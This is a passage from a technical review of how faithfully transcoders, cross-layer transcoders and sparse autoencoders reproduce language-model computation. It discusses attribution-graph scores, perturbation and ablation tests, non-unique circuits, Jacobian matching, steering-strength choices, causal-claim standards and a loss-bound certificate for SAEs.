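Ameisen and colleagues had found the same ambiguity in their own work, where their CLT replaced the chain of seven Copenhagen features with features in layer 1. Collapsing chains like this is one reason paths in the CLT's graphs are shorter. For a capital-city analogy, they are 2.3 steps long instead of 3.7.

The favourable reading is that the seven features are one feature that the model strengthens as it goes. Keeping them separate makes a graph longer without explaining anything more. It also makes the graph fragile, because nobody can trace the chain back past a feature that the transcoders miss. If each of the seven had an independent 90 percent chance of being in the graph, all seven would be there only 48 percent of the time.

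In another part of the same graph, some Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT's graph leaves this out. Ameisen and colleagues say the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful to the extent that this mutual strengthening also happens in the original model. The claim is conditional because the per-layer transcoders are also a replacement for the model, so the strengthening may not occur in the model itself.

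The Boolean network paper proposes a way to distinguish the two readings. If several layers add to the same direction without using each other's results, they are effectively one large layer, and it's reasonable to describe them with one feature. If one layer writes something new that a later layer reads and transforms, the computation has separate steps. Denmark and Copenhagen presumably have different directions, so the interaction between them looks like separate steps, while the seven Copenhagen features look more like one step repeated. To check, researchers could block the Denmark feature in the original model and see whether the later Copenhagen features weaken.

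Path lengths don't show whether a CLT has left out a real step or a redundant one, because either omission shortens a path by the same amount. The replacement score doesn't show this either, since a CLT that had learned the shortcut in the Boolean network would have no errors and a score of 1.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

All these cases assume that the model has one true mechanism for the replacement to match. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability can identify a single explanation, even when that explanation is built from the network's own neurons. They trained networks small enough that they could examine every candidate explanation.

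Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran each circuit, meaning a subset of the network's neurons and connections, with everything else removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. Many combinations of these gates compute XOR. For example, one combination checks that at least one input is true but not both, and another checks that the first is true without the second or the second without the first. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

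They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could correspond to each algorithm's variables. They tested each match with interventions, as in causal abstraction. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

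These numbers partly reflect how weak the test for circuits is. XOR has only four cases, so a circuit can easily agree with the network on all of them, with some noise added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simpler example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The circuit containing only $A$ always gives the right output, and so does the circuit containing only $B$. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which to choose, because they are the same size.

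Intervening on one node at a time settles this case. If we set $A$ to 0 when the input is 1, the real network still outputs 1, so the $A$ circuit is wrong. If we set $A$ to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, so the $B$ circuit is wrong too. Only the circuit containing both nodes passes. But interventions won't always leave only one explanation, since the matches that Méloux and colleagues found between algorithms and neurons had already passed an intervention test.

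There are reasons to expect the same problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some must produce nearly the same output, and if the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, small differences in output won't change that answer. The proof shows that alternative circuits exist, but not that researchers will run into them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of particular groups of neurons in pre-trained models. It found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The margin argument might suggest the reverse, so the two papers probably count different kinds of alternatives.

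One reply is that different circuits may implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, a search finds different circuits when the input text changes within the same task, but that these circuits are functionally interchangeable. If so, researchers can disagree about which parts belong in the circuit without disagreeing about what the model computes. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varies the choices researchers make in their analysis, finds that its circuits are not interchangeable. Neither paper's results cover graphs made of learned features, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether those are equally ambiguous.

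Some non-uniqueness is also harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any interpretation depends on a chosen level of detail, so the same circuit must have several interpretations. For example, "it adds the numbers" and "it adds the last digits and carries the one" can both be true. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by fixing the level of detail and counting only explanations that conflict, either because they use different algorithms or because they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

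Not everyone insists that an explanation be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a model might accept several explanations, as long as they agree about the effects of whatever that person plans to do. In the network with nodes $A$ and $B$, either small circuit predicts the output perfectly, but if someone trusted the $A$ circuit and deleted $A$ to stop the network from outputting 1, the network would still output 1.

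## Testing whether the mechanism is the model's own

In the network with nodes $A$ and $B$, changing one node at a time showed which circuits were wrong, because the real network responded differently from them. Researchers can test a replacement for a language model similarly, by making the same change inside the replacement and the original and comparing the effects on later layers.

### Perturbing both models

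Ameisen and colleagues run this test on the local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on a prompt and build the local replacement model for it.
2. Choose a token and a layer, and make the same change to the residual stream there in both models.
3. Run both models onwards, with attention weights frozen at their original values in both.
4. At each later layer, subtract each model's unperturbed activations from its perturbed ones.
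5. Compare the two differences by cosine similarity and by normalised squared error.

The reconstruction errors stay fixed at their recorded values. The two models then agree exactly before the perturbation, so any later difference comes from how they respond to it. If $h$ is the input to an MLP layer, $\delta$ is the change in that input and $\varepsilon$ is the recorded error, the replacement's output changes by

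$$[\text{TC}(h+\delta) + \varepsilon] - [\text{TC}(h) + \varepsilon] = \text{TC}(h+\delta) - \text{TC}(h)$$

The error cancels out. But in the original layer, the part that the transcoder misses would usually change too, so a poor score can mean that features are missing, not only that the existing features compute something incorrectly.

Ameisen and colleagues make three kinds of change: adding a feature's encoder vector (the direction the feature reads), adding a random direction, and changing a feature in an earlier layer. They think the third is closest to the changes that occur on real text. A random direction may lie in fairly inactive dimensions, and the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder directions.

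The kind of change matters in the invented network, where the original layer outputs $b + c$ and the transcoder outputs $2b$. On a token where $b$ and $c$ are both 2, these are the changes in output:

| Perturbation | Original layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Set $b$ and $c$ to 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Set only $c$ to 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Set only $b$ to 0 | −2 | −4 |

An earlier feature that wrote to both $b$ and $c$ would change them together, and the transcoder would pass the test. A change in a random direction would usually expose the difference between the transcoder and the model. That failure matters only if something changes $c$ without $b$, either on unusual text or in an experiment.

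### How closely the responses agree

One layer after the perturbation, Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If $c$ is now the cosine similarity and $r$ is the length of the replacement's response divided by the length of the original's, then

$$\text{normalised error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With $c = 0.8$ and equal lengths, this is $1 + 1 - 1.6 = 0.4$. So one layer later, the replacement's response is probably close to the right size but points about 37 degrees away from the true one. Across layers and kinds of perturbation, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model had cosine similarities of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

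These scores may be easier to reach than they look. If the comparison uses the residual stream, both models carry the perturbation itself forward unchanged. Suppose the perturbation has length 1 and changes the original MLP layer's output by a perpendicular vector of length 0.5. A replacement whose output didn't change at all would still have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.89$. Reporting this baseline would make the other scores easier to judge.

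Agreement gets worse over later layers. The direction of the response drifts gradually, but its size can be far off. If the replacement's response still had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the original model's but were three times too long, the normalised error would be 5.2, while predicting no change at all would score 1. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation steps are the cause. In the original model, a perturbation that enlarges the residual stream also increases the number that the next normalisation step divides by, which dampens the effect. The local replacement model still divides by the number recorded before the perturbation.

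Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they had lower reconstruction error and better graph scores. Researchers who choose a CLT by those measures may therefore get one that responds less like the model.

Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine scores to CLTs. Their normalised error was lower one layer later but grew slightly faster after that, perhaps because errors build up along shorter paths in a CLT. These results are weak evidence that CLTs don't often skip steps, since CLTs should have done noticeably worse if skipping were common and the test were good at detecting it.

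### Comparing the graph with ablations

A second check is whether an attribution graph predicts the effects of ablating features in the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much each later feature's activation changed, as a fraction of its original value. They compared this change with the ablated feature's influence on the later feature in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph and no effect in the model, or the reverse.

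They also measured how much each ablation changed the model's output, using KL divergence. A feature's influence along all paths to the output predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than its activation strength did. The longer paths in the graph therefore contain information about the model.

The correlation of 0.72 ignores sign because influence is an absolute quantity. A graph that showed one feature promoting another could score just as well even if the first actually suppressed the second. Some of the agreement also comes from how the experiment works.

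### Effects that are bound to appear

Suppose feature $A$ contributes 2 to feature $B$'s reading of 5. A researcher turns $A$ off by removing what it writes to the residual stream, then applies $B$'s encoder to the result. $B$'s reading falls to 3, but this only repeats the arithmetic used to compute the edge from $A$ to $B$ in the graph. $B$ belongs to the CLT, and the original model's MLP layers may not have responded to the change.

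Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct effects like this are nearly certain to appear when attention is frozen, and certain if the intervention ends at the layer where $B$ reads. The knock-on effects are informative because they depend on how the original model's layers react. If the graph shows $A$ activating $B$, $B$ activating $C$, and $C$ promoting a word, the tests are whether $C$ weakens and whether the word becomes less likely.

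Ameisen and colleagues tested a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition by suppressing features in the model. The model answers "calc: 36+59=" with 95, and the graph for this prompt has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the later features for the last digit weakened too, while the paths for approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92.

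*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects more generally that judging a CLT by its outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same output. It adds that researchers also measure the effect of changing a feature by the original model's output. This is a fair criticism of output tests. Comparing activations layer by layer is a better test, since two mechanisms with the same output may produce different intermediate values, but it still can't distinguish mechanisms that respond the same way to every change the researcher tries.

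### Constrained and iterative patching

A CLT feature writes to many layers, which makes it hard to change without counting part of its effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes 1 unit each to the outputs of layers 2 and 3, and that in the original model layer 3 produces its unit in response to layer 2's. If a researcher adds 1 unit at layer 2 and lets the model run, layer 3 produces its own unit. If the researcher also adds the feature's unit at layer 3, the total there is 2 instead of 1.

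Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate once what each MLP output in the range would be with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values. The original model then runs freely from the end of the range. This shows only how the model's later layers respond if the feature changes by this amount and nothing else in the range reacts.

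Iterative patching recalculates the features inside the patched range of layers, so a change to one feature can alter the next before the result goes back into the original model. It estimates the feature's whole effect, but within the range that estimate comes from the replacement model. Errors also build up as activations pass repeatedly through encoders and decoders. For checking a graph, Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching, which is simpler and more precise because it limits indirect effects.

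This method's weakness is that the result depends on where the range of layers ends. A short range leaves out much of what the feature writes, while a long one fixes the layers whose response the researcher wants to see. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layers 13 and later that promote parts of the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extended further. Predicting how the effect varies with the range is a more demanding test than checking whether the answer changes. But in most of their experiments, they tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect, which favours the graph.

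### Choosing the strength

The researcher also has to choose how strongly to change each feature. Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues usually reverse its activation, multiplying it by −1. For a feature representing words with "A" as their second letter, −1 had only a minor effect on the acronym, and a clear effect required −5. When they add a feature that wasn't active, they often use a strength well above its normal range. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so a normal-sized change leaves the rest of it working. That is plausible, but trying larger changes until one works also gives an explanation more chances to pass the test.

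*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested how much choices such as steering strength and feature affect a well-known result. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues reported that Haiku plans its rhymes. Suppressing the features for the planned word and adding another word's feature changed the end of the line, but only when they intervened at the line break before that line. They did not report the steering strength. Jacopin tried the same kind of intervention on seven combinations of small open models, open CLTs and rhymes, with eight strengths each. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one combination, using a different feature for the new word changed the increase in its probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold.

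The intervention worked at a single position in all seven cases, as in Haiku, but that position was the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, or one token earlier. Intervening at the line break had no effect. The new word became likely enough to change the text in only two cases, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Random features also had their greatest effect at the end of the prompt, though in those two cases it was far smaller than the intervention's, so the position partly reflects where the output is most sensitive to any change.

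Jacopin then left out the CLTs and copied the entire residual stream at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. Jacopin treats these results as limiting the original finding, not refuting it, because the models are much smaller than Haiku and the features came from a different search. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which found planned rhymes in Qwen3 models, supports that reading. The experiments still show that a successful intervention at one position, with one strength, is weak evidence of a mechanism.

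### Matching Jacobians

Instead of testing responses after training, researchers could train a transcoder to respond correctly. For a small change $\delta$ in its input, a layer's output changes by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each output changes with each input. Olah proposes adding a penalty on the difference between the two layers' Jacobians:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

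This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. A model with 2,560 dimensions in its residual stream has about 6.6 million entries per layer at every token, so calculating them all would be extremely expensive. A random vector $v$ gives a cheap estimate. If its entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then for any matrix $M$

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|Mv\|_2^2 = \|M\|_F^2$$

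Training only needs $J_{\text{MLP}}v$ and $J_{\text{TC}}v$, which are cheap to compute.

The penalty is nonzero for the transcoder that memorised the point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$, even though its output on $p$ is exactly right. In the original absolute-value layer, each of the first three outputs depends only on its own input, so that part of the Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The memorising feature writes $2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - 5$ to all three outputs, so every entry is 2. The squared differences are 1 for each of the three diagonal entries and 4 for each of the six others, so they sum to 27. With random vectors whose entries are 1 or −1, the estimate is 75 a quarter of the time and 11 otherwise, which averages to 27 as well.

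Olah added the penalty in the toy problem and the memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the three inputs stayed slightly rotated. The penalty clearly worked, but he tested it on a single layer where he knew the right answer.

A transcoder could also get around a sparsity penalty on activation strengths. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias might be active at a strength of only 0.01 but have a slope of 10, so it would add a lot to the Jacobian and almost nothing to the penalty. Olah found that the tanh penalty helps significantly because it is closer to counting active features. He also suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

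A perfect match may not be desirable. If a model in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of those neurons also helps to represent other things. When only that feature is active, Olah would expect the Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones from the neurons' other roles. Matching the small ones would copy interference into the explanation. He therefore wants the match to improve without becoming exact, which leaves open how close it should be.

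### Jacobians and layer swaps in real models

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how closely a transcoder's Jacobian matches the MLP's in real language models, without training for the match. They treated each Jacobian as one long vector and computed the cosine similarity between the two, a measure taken from *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open transcoder scored about 0.3. Even after the best rescaling, a score of 0.3 leaves 91 percent of the squared size of the MLP's Jacobian unexplained.

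Almost all of the match came from features that closely copied single neurons, which alone scored about as well as the whole transcoder. The remaining features scored about 0.05. Keeping only each layer's most active neurons scored as well as or better than the transcoder in late layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the features that don't closely copy single neurons do little to explain the model's local behaviour.

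Shabalin and Piotrowski's evidence is strong enough to cast doubt on the other features. But the Jacobian weights all input directions equally, including those in which real activations hardly vary, so a feature could respond correctly to natural changes and still score badly. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they tested only the first-order match, not responses to interventions.

They also looked at two open cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They take this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers aren't faithful. This is consistent with *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which found that CLTs can skip steps in the model's computation. But a feature that correctly summarised neurons in several layers would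 also look unlike any one of them.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses sparse adapters to approximate the difference between a base model and a reasoning model. With all the adapters in place, the most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's on 9.2 percent of tokens at an L0 of 10, compared with 39.2 percent for the base model alone. The paper then replaces only the first few layers, the last few, or a single layer, and measures the KL divergence from the reasoning model. An adapter that had learned to correct its neighbours' mistakes would do badly in this test when those neighbours were absent.

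The adapters passed this test, as the KL divergence fell steadily when more of the reasoning model's own layers were kept. When the researchers removed the bridging loss from training, the activations still matched closely, but the KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially. Matching activations across the whole model was evidently not enough to make each layer a good copy by itself.

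### Unusual text and a known mechanism

Another option is to run the original and replacement models, without changing their internals, on text unlike the transcoder's training data. Lange suggested trying this on real language models as well as toy ones. If the replacement matched the original on this text, including its mistakes, the match would be hard to explain as a coincidence. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the transcoder may have the wrong mechanism or may only lack features for that kind of text. Training the transcoder on some of the unusual text and testing it on the rest could help tell these apart, since training should add missing features more easily than it corrects a wrong mechanism.

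Researchers can also check a CLT on a task whose mechanism they already know. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work traced this ability partly to MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it.

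The Goodfire team trained a CLT with 589,824 features and an L0 of 79, built the attribution graph for this one prompt, and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and calculated how strongly each feature promoted every possible answer. To do this, they summed the feature's decoder vectors over all later layers, multiplied the sum by the feature's strength, and took the dot product with each answer's output direction.

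Many features were relevant, and some fired in ordinary text just before the larger of several numbers. But their pattern across starting years often differed from the neurons'. The strongest feature for the answer 18 promoted high numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, though the task is to predict a larger one. Another promoted even numbers after odd starting years, and also fired on "and" in phrases such as "pros and cons".

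Goodfire interprets this as a success for finding interpretable features, with hints that CLTs break up the computation differently from the model. The comparison can't establish more than that, because selecting features from one prompt favours those specialised for the year 11, the dot product misses any effect that passes through later features, and the team ran no perturbations. Suppressing the supposed lookup feature in GPT-2 and trying other starting years would show whether its role is as narrow as the CLT suggests.

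## Deciding how much faithfulness a claim needs

Whether a decomposition is faithful enough depends on what a researcher wants to claim from it. For example, Goodfire's experiment on GPT-2 small supports the claim that some CLT features are relevant to predicting years, but not the claim that the model predicts years in the way those features suggest.

### From "this feature contributed" to "nothing else was involved"

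*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using a three-rung ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A claim on the bottom rung is that two things occur together. A claim on the middle rung is that changing one changes the other, on average over some set of prompts. A claim on the top rung is that changing one would have changed the other in a particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one.

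The main example is a model refusing a request. If an activation predicts whether the model will refuse, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable from that activation. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, they can also claim a causal effect on refusal under the conditions they tested. Neither result shows that they have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention would work on new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

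Joshi and colleagues consider claims on the top rung largely unverifiable unless someone has made the change in question. These claims are easier to check in language models than in most subjects, because a researcher can rerun exactly the same prompt with one activation changed.

People make claims of very different strength from an attribution graph, such as that a feature contributed to the answer, that a route through the graph is the main one, or that nothing else was involved. None of these papers sets a limit on how much unexplained error is acceptable for each claim, so any limit is an inference from the ladder and the graph scores.

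The claim that a feature contributed can be true even if the decomposition leaves a large residual. When a researcher suppresses the feature in the original model, everything the decomposition missed is still there. Those missed parts are other, unidentified causes, and they don't cancel the feature's effect. But the decomposition's errors can make the feature's label wrong. If a feature mixes two true features, the experiment can't show which one mattered.

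Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. In the Dallas example, suppressing the Dallas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. When they then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step, but not that this was its only route to the answer, and the graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

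Replacing a feature is a better test than suppressing it. Damage to almost any important part of the model could make "Austin" less likely, but it would be very unlikely to make the model name the capital of California instead. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes a more general version of this point about testing whether models reuse the real basis for a decision when they explain it. A variable can be present in the activations without affecting the output, and disturbing a component can change the output for reasons unrelated to the variable. The paper therefore calls for controls matched to the particular variable, which can rule out that any disturbance would have had the same effect.

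*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that even a successful intervention can bypass the model's natural computation. For example, strongly activating a "say Austin" feature near the end of the network could make the model output "Austin" on a prompt about France. This would show that the feature can produce that output, but not that the model uses the feature on the Dallas prompt.

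A component can contribute to a behaviour even if removing it has no effect. Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In a network that outputs 1 if either $A$ or $B$ is 1, each node is sufficient and neither is necessary, so removing $A$ alone changes nothing when both are 1. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity a somewhat restrictive standard because they often see several mechanisms working in parallel.

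### A graph with a replacement score of 0.61

In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which has a replacement score of 0.61, 39 percent of the influence on the answer "telephone" starts at error nodes. Suppose that one route runs through a feature for ways of contacting people. (The feature and its share of the influence are invented here, but the scores are real.)

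The 39 percent has little bearing on whether this feature contributed. If suppressing the feature in the original model made "telephone" much less likely, and suppressing other features equally strongly didn't, the claim would hold even if the replacement score were only 0.37, as it is for per-layer transcoders on this prompt.

Claiming that a route is the main one requires a limit on how much influence its rivals could carry. Suppose the route carries 45 percent of the influence, the other visible routes carry 16 percent, and errors account for the remaining 39 percent. A hidden route made entirely of errors could carry at most 39 percent, which is less than 45. But the errors could also be missing parts of a visible rival, which would bring that rival up to 55 percent. To rule this out, the route has to carry more than half of all the influence, which here means more than 82 percent of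 what the features explain. With per-layer transcoders, no route starting at the prompt could meet this standard.

A claim about a late step is easier to support, because influence that starts at errors in early layers may still pass through the contact feature on its way to the answer. In the earlier small graph, which had a replacement score of 0.40, the feature $f_2$ supplied 80 percent of the output's input. A researcher could say that the answer came mainly through $f_2$ without knowing where half of $f_2$'s input came from.

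This arithmetic can weaken a claim but can't establish one, because the shares ignore signs and describe the local replacement model. The researcher would still have to block the route in the original model. If this removed most of the model's preference for "telephone", and blocking each visible alternative removed much less, the researcher could reasonably call the blocked route the main one for this prompt. Joshi and colleagues likewise caution that ablating any circuit shows the effect of that particular ablation, but doesn't show that the circuit is the only place the behaviour could come from.

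With 39 percent of the influence unexplained, one can't claim that nothing else was involved. One could test the errors by replacing them with their average values in the original model. Doing this to the errors at the last word removed most of Gemma-2-2B's performance on the subject-verb task. If the model still answered "telephone" after the same replacement, the errors would not be necessary on this prompt, but they might still have supported the answer alongside the features.

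A more modest claim is that the errors weren't large enough to decide the answer. Suppose "telephone" leads the next most likely token by 2 in raw score. If the errors contribute 0.5 to this lead, counting their effects through later features, the model would give the same answer without them, but not if they contribute 2.5. Even a replacement score of 1 couldn't support the full claim, because that score leaves out inactive features and the causes of the attention weights.

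The residual also matters when a researcher wants to say that something didn't happen. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyming words in about half of the poems they examined, which supports the claim that Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes. They point out that their CLT may have missed such features in the other half, so their results don't show that Haiku improvised those rhymes.

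### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, June 2026) proposes a formal test of whether an SAE is faithful enough. The test is whether the SAE's reconstructions keep enough information to prove a limit on the original model's average loss over all text of the same kind, not only the sample tested.

The proof compares three versions of the model. $M$ is the original, and $S \circ M$ is the model with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in at one layer. The proxy $h_G$ is $S \circ M$ with the SAE limited to a pool $G$ of features that were active on a separate calibration text. The risk $R$ of a version is its average loss over all text. Loss is measured in bits, and each prediction is mixed half and half with a uniform guess, so any two losses differ by at most a fixed $\Delta$, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

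1. On any text, the original model's loss can exceed the spliced model's by no more than the difference between them. If $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the average size of this difference, then $R(M) \le R(S \circ M) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}}$.
2. The spliced model and the proxy are identical unless the text calls for a feature outside the pool. This happens with probability $\eta$, and their losses can then differ by at most $\Delta$, so $R(S \circ M) \le R(h_G) + \Delta\eta$.
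3. Together these give

$$R(M) \;\le\; R(h_G) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta$$

The three terms on the right are the proxy's risk, the loss gap and a penalty for features missing from the pool. Researchers can only estimate them from a sample of $N$ texts, so the final bound adds a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The SAE passes if the bound is below the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B.

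At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, which add up to 7.17. The margin for 10,000 texts raises the bound to 7.92. A stricter version, which has to hold for every possible pool of the same size, gives 13.74, so the SAE passes both. The results for all the layers they tested are:

| Layer | KL divergence (bits) | Top-1 agreement | Loss gap (bits) | Bound with unlimited text (bits) | Texts needed to pass the stricter version |
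|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.008 | 10.42 | 26.29 | Never passes |
| 8 | 11.14 | 0.000 | 9.86 | 25.24 | Never passes |
| 12 | 7.70 | 0.147 | 6.84 | 19.32 | Never passes |
| 16 | 5.93 | 0.181 | 5.45 | 17.05 | Never passes |
| 20 | 3.87 | 0.362 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 450,000 |
| 24 | 2.96 | 0.466 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 150,000 |
| 28 | 3.06 | 0.496 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 1.11 | 0.670 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 10,000 |

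No amount of test text would bring the bound for layers 4 to 16 down to 16.97 bits. But layer 16 fails by only 0.08 bits, and missing features account for 0.88 bits of its bound, so more calibration text might let it pass. At layer 30, using eight times as much calibration text cut the share of texts with missing features from 25 percent to 0.3 percent. More calibration text would not be enough at layers 4, 8 and 12, because the other two terms are already too large.

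In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the bounds were nearly the same at every layer tested from 0 to 10, although the stricter version varied more. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal conclude that the effect of depth depends on how the model and its SAEs were trained.

The test is easy to pass because the proxy's risk already includes most of the damage from splicing, and the bound then adds the loss gap again. Since Llama's own loss is 5.29 bits on this measure, an SAE with no missing features could add about 5.8 bits to the loss and still pass. The SAE at layer 20 passes with a gap of 3.45 bits, so the spliced model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about one eleventh of the smoothed probability that the original model gives it. The two models agree on the most likely token only 36 percent of the time. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible of four endings, accuracy falls from 63 to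 44 percent, and guessing would score 25.

The certificate is also a roundabout way to bound the model's loss. Measuring the original model directly on the same 10,000 texts gives a bound of 5.50 bits, compared with 7.92 through the SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and reply, fairly, that the direct bound contains no information about the SAE. But most of that information is in the loss gap, which their method can also bound separately. At layer 30, the average gap is at most about 1.15 bits with 95 percent confidence. That seems more useful to someone choosing an SAE than knowing that a sum of three terms is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly.

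The results also depend on how many features the test allows. To treat all SAEs alike, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest features on each token, but the Llama SAEs were trained with 192 per token. The layer 30 SAE passed after about 1,000 texts with 128 features, but needed about 774,000 with 16. Some of the damage at earlier layers may therefore come from keeping only a third of the usual number of features. The texts were also only 32 tokens long.

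The certificate doesn't cover mechanism or the meaning of features, as its authors say. Assigning the feature strengths to randomly chosen features greatly increased the loss gap in all three models they tested, which shows that the learned directions matter for prediction. But they note that a dictionary of meaningless features could be just as sensitive to this shuffling.

### Fixed cut-offs, progress and particular claims

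The certificate is a fixed cut-off with a clear meaning, and nobody can move it after seeing the results. Cut-offs on the usual scores are harder to justify. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that all its sparse replacement layers have errors that are, on average, less than 0.3 times as long as the outputs, and that they explain more than 60 percent of the variance. These standards differ, because a layer that explains 60 percent of the variance has an error about 0.63 times as long as the centred output. Whether a layer looks good enough could therefore depend on which measure the researcher chose.

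Ameisen and colleagues use graph scores to guide improvements in training and to flag prompts that their method handles badly, not as "fundamental quantities to be optimized". This is sensible, especially since their larger cross-layer transcoders got better graph scores but responded slightly less like the original model. But measuring progress doesn't settle whether a particular result is good enough. For example, knowing that per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 on the "telephone" prompt doesn't help someone decide what to believe about the graph that scored 0.61.

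The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* judges the evidence for each claim in its own setting instead of giving a whole paper one score. Joshi and colleagues similarly want researchers to state exactly what they are trying to measure, which interventions would measure it, and which explanations their evidence can't tell apart.

The weakness of this approach is that it relies on researchers to state their claims and assumptions clearly. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten deliberately chosen interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers often presented faithfulness scores or ablation effects as causal support without stating those assumptions. In a second audit, two people reviewed 30 papers and found a similar pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and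 Liu want authors to state whether a claim is causal, how the evidence identifies the cause, and what they are assuming. They also want authors to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

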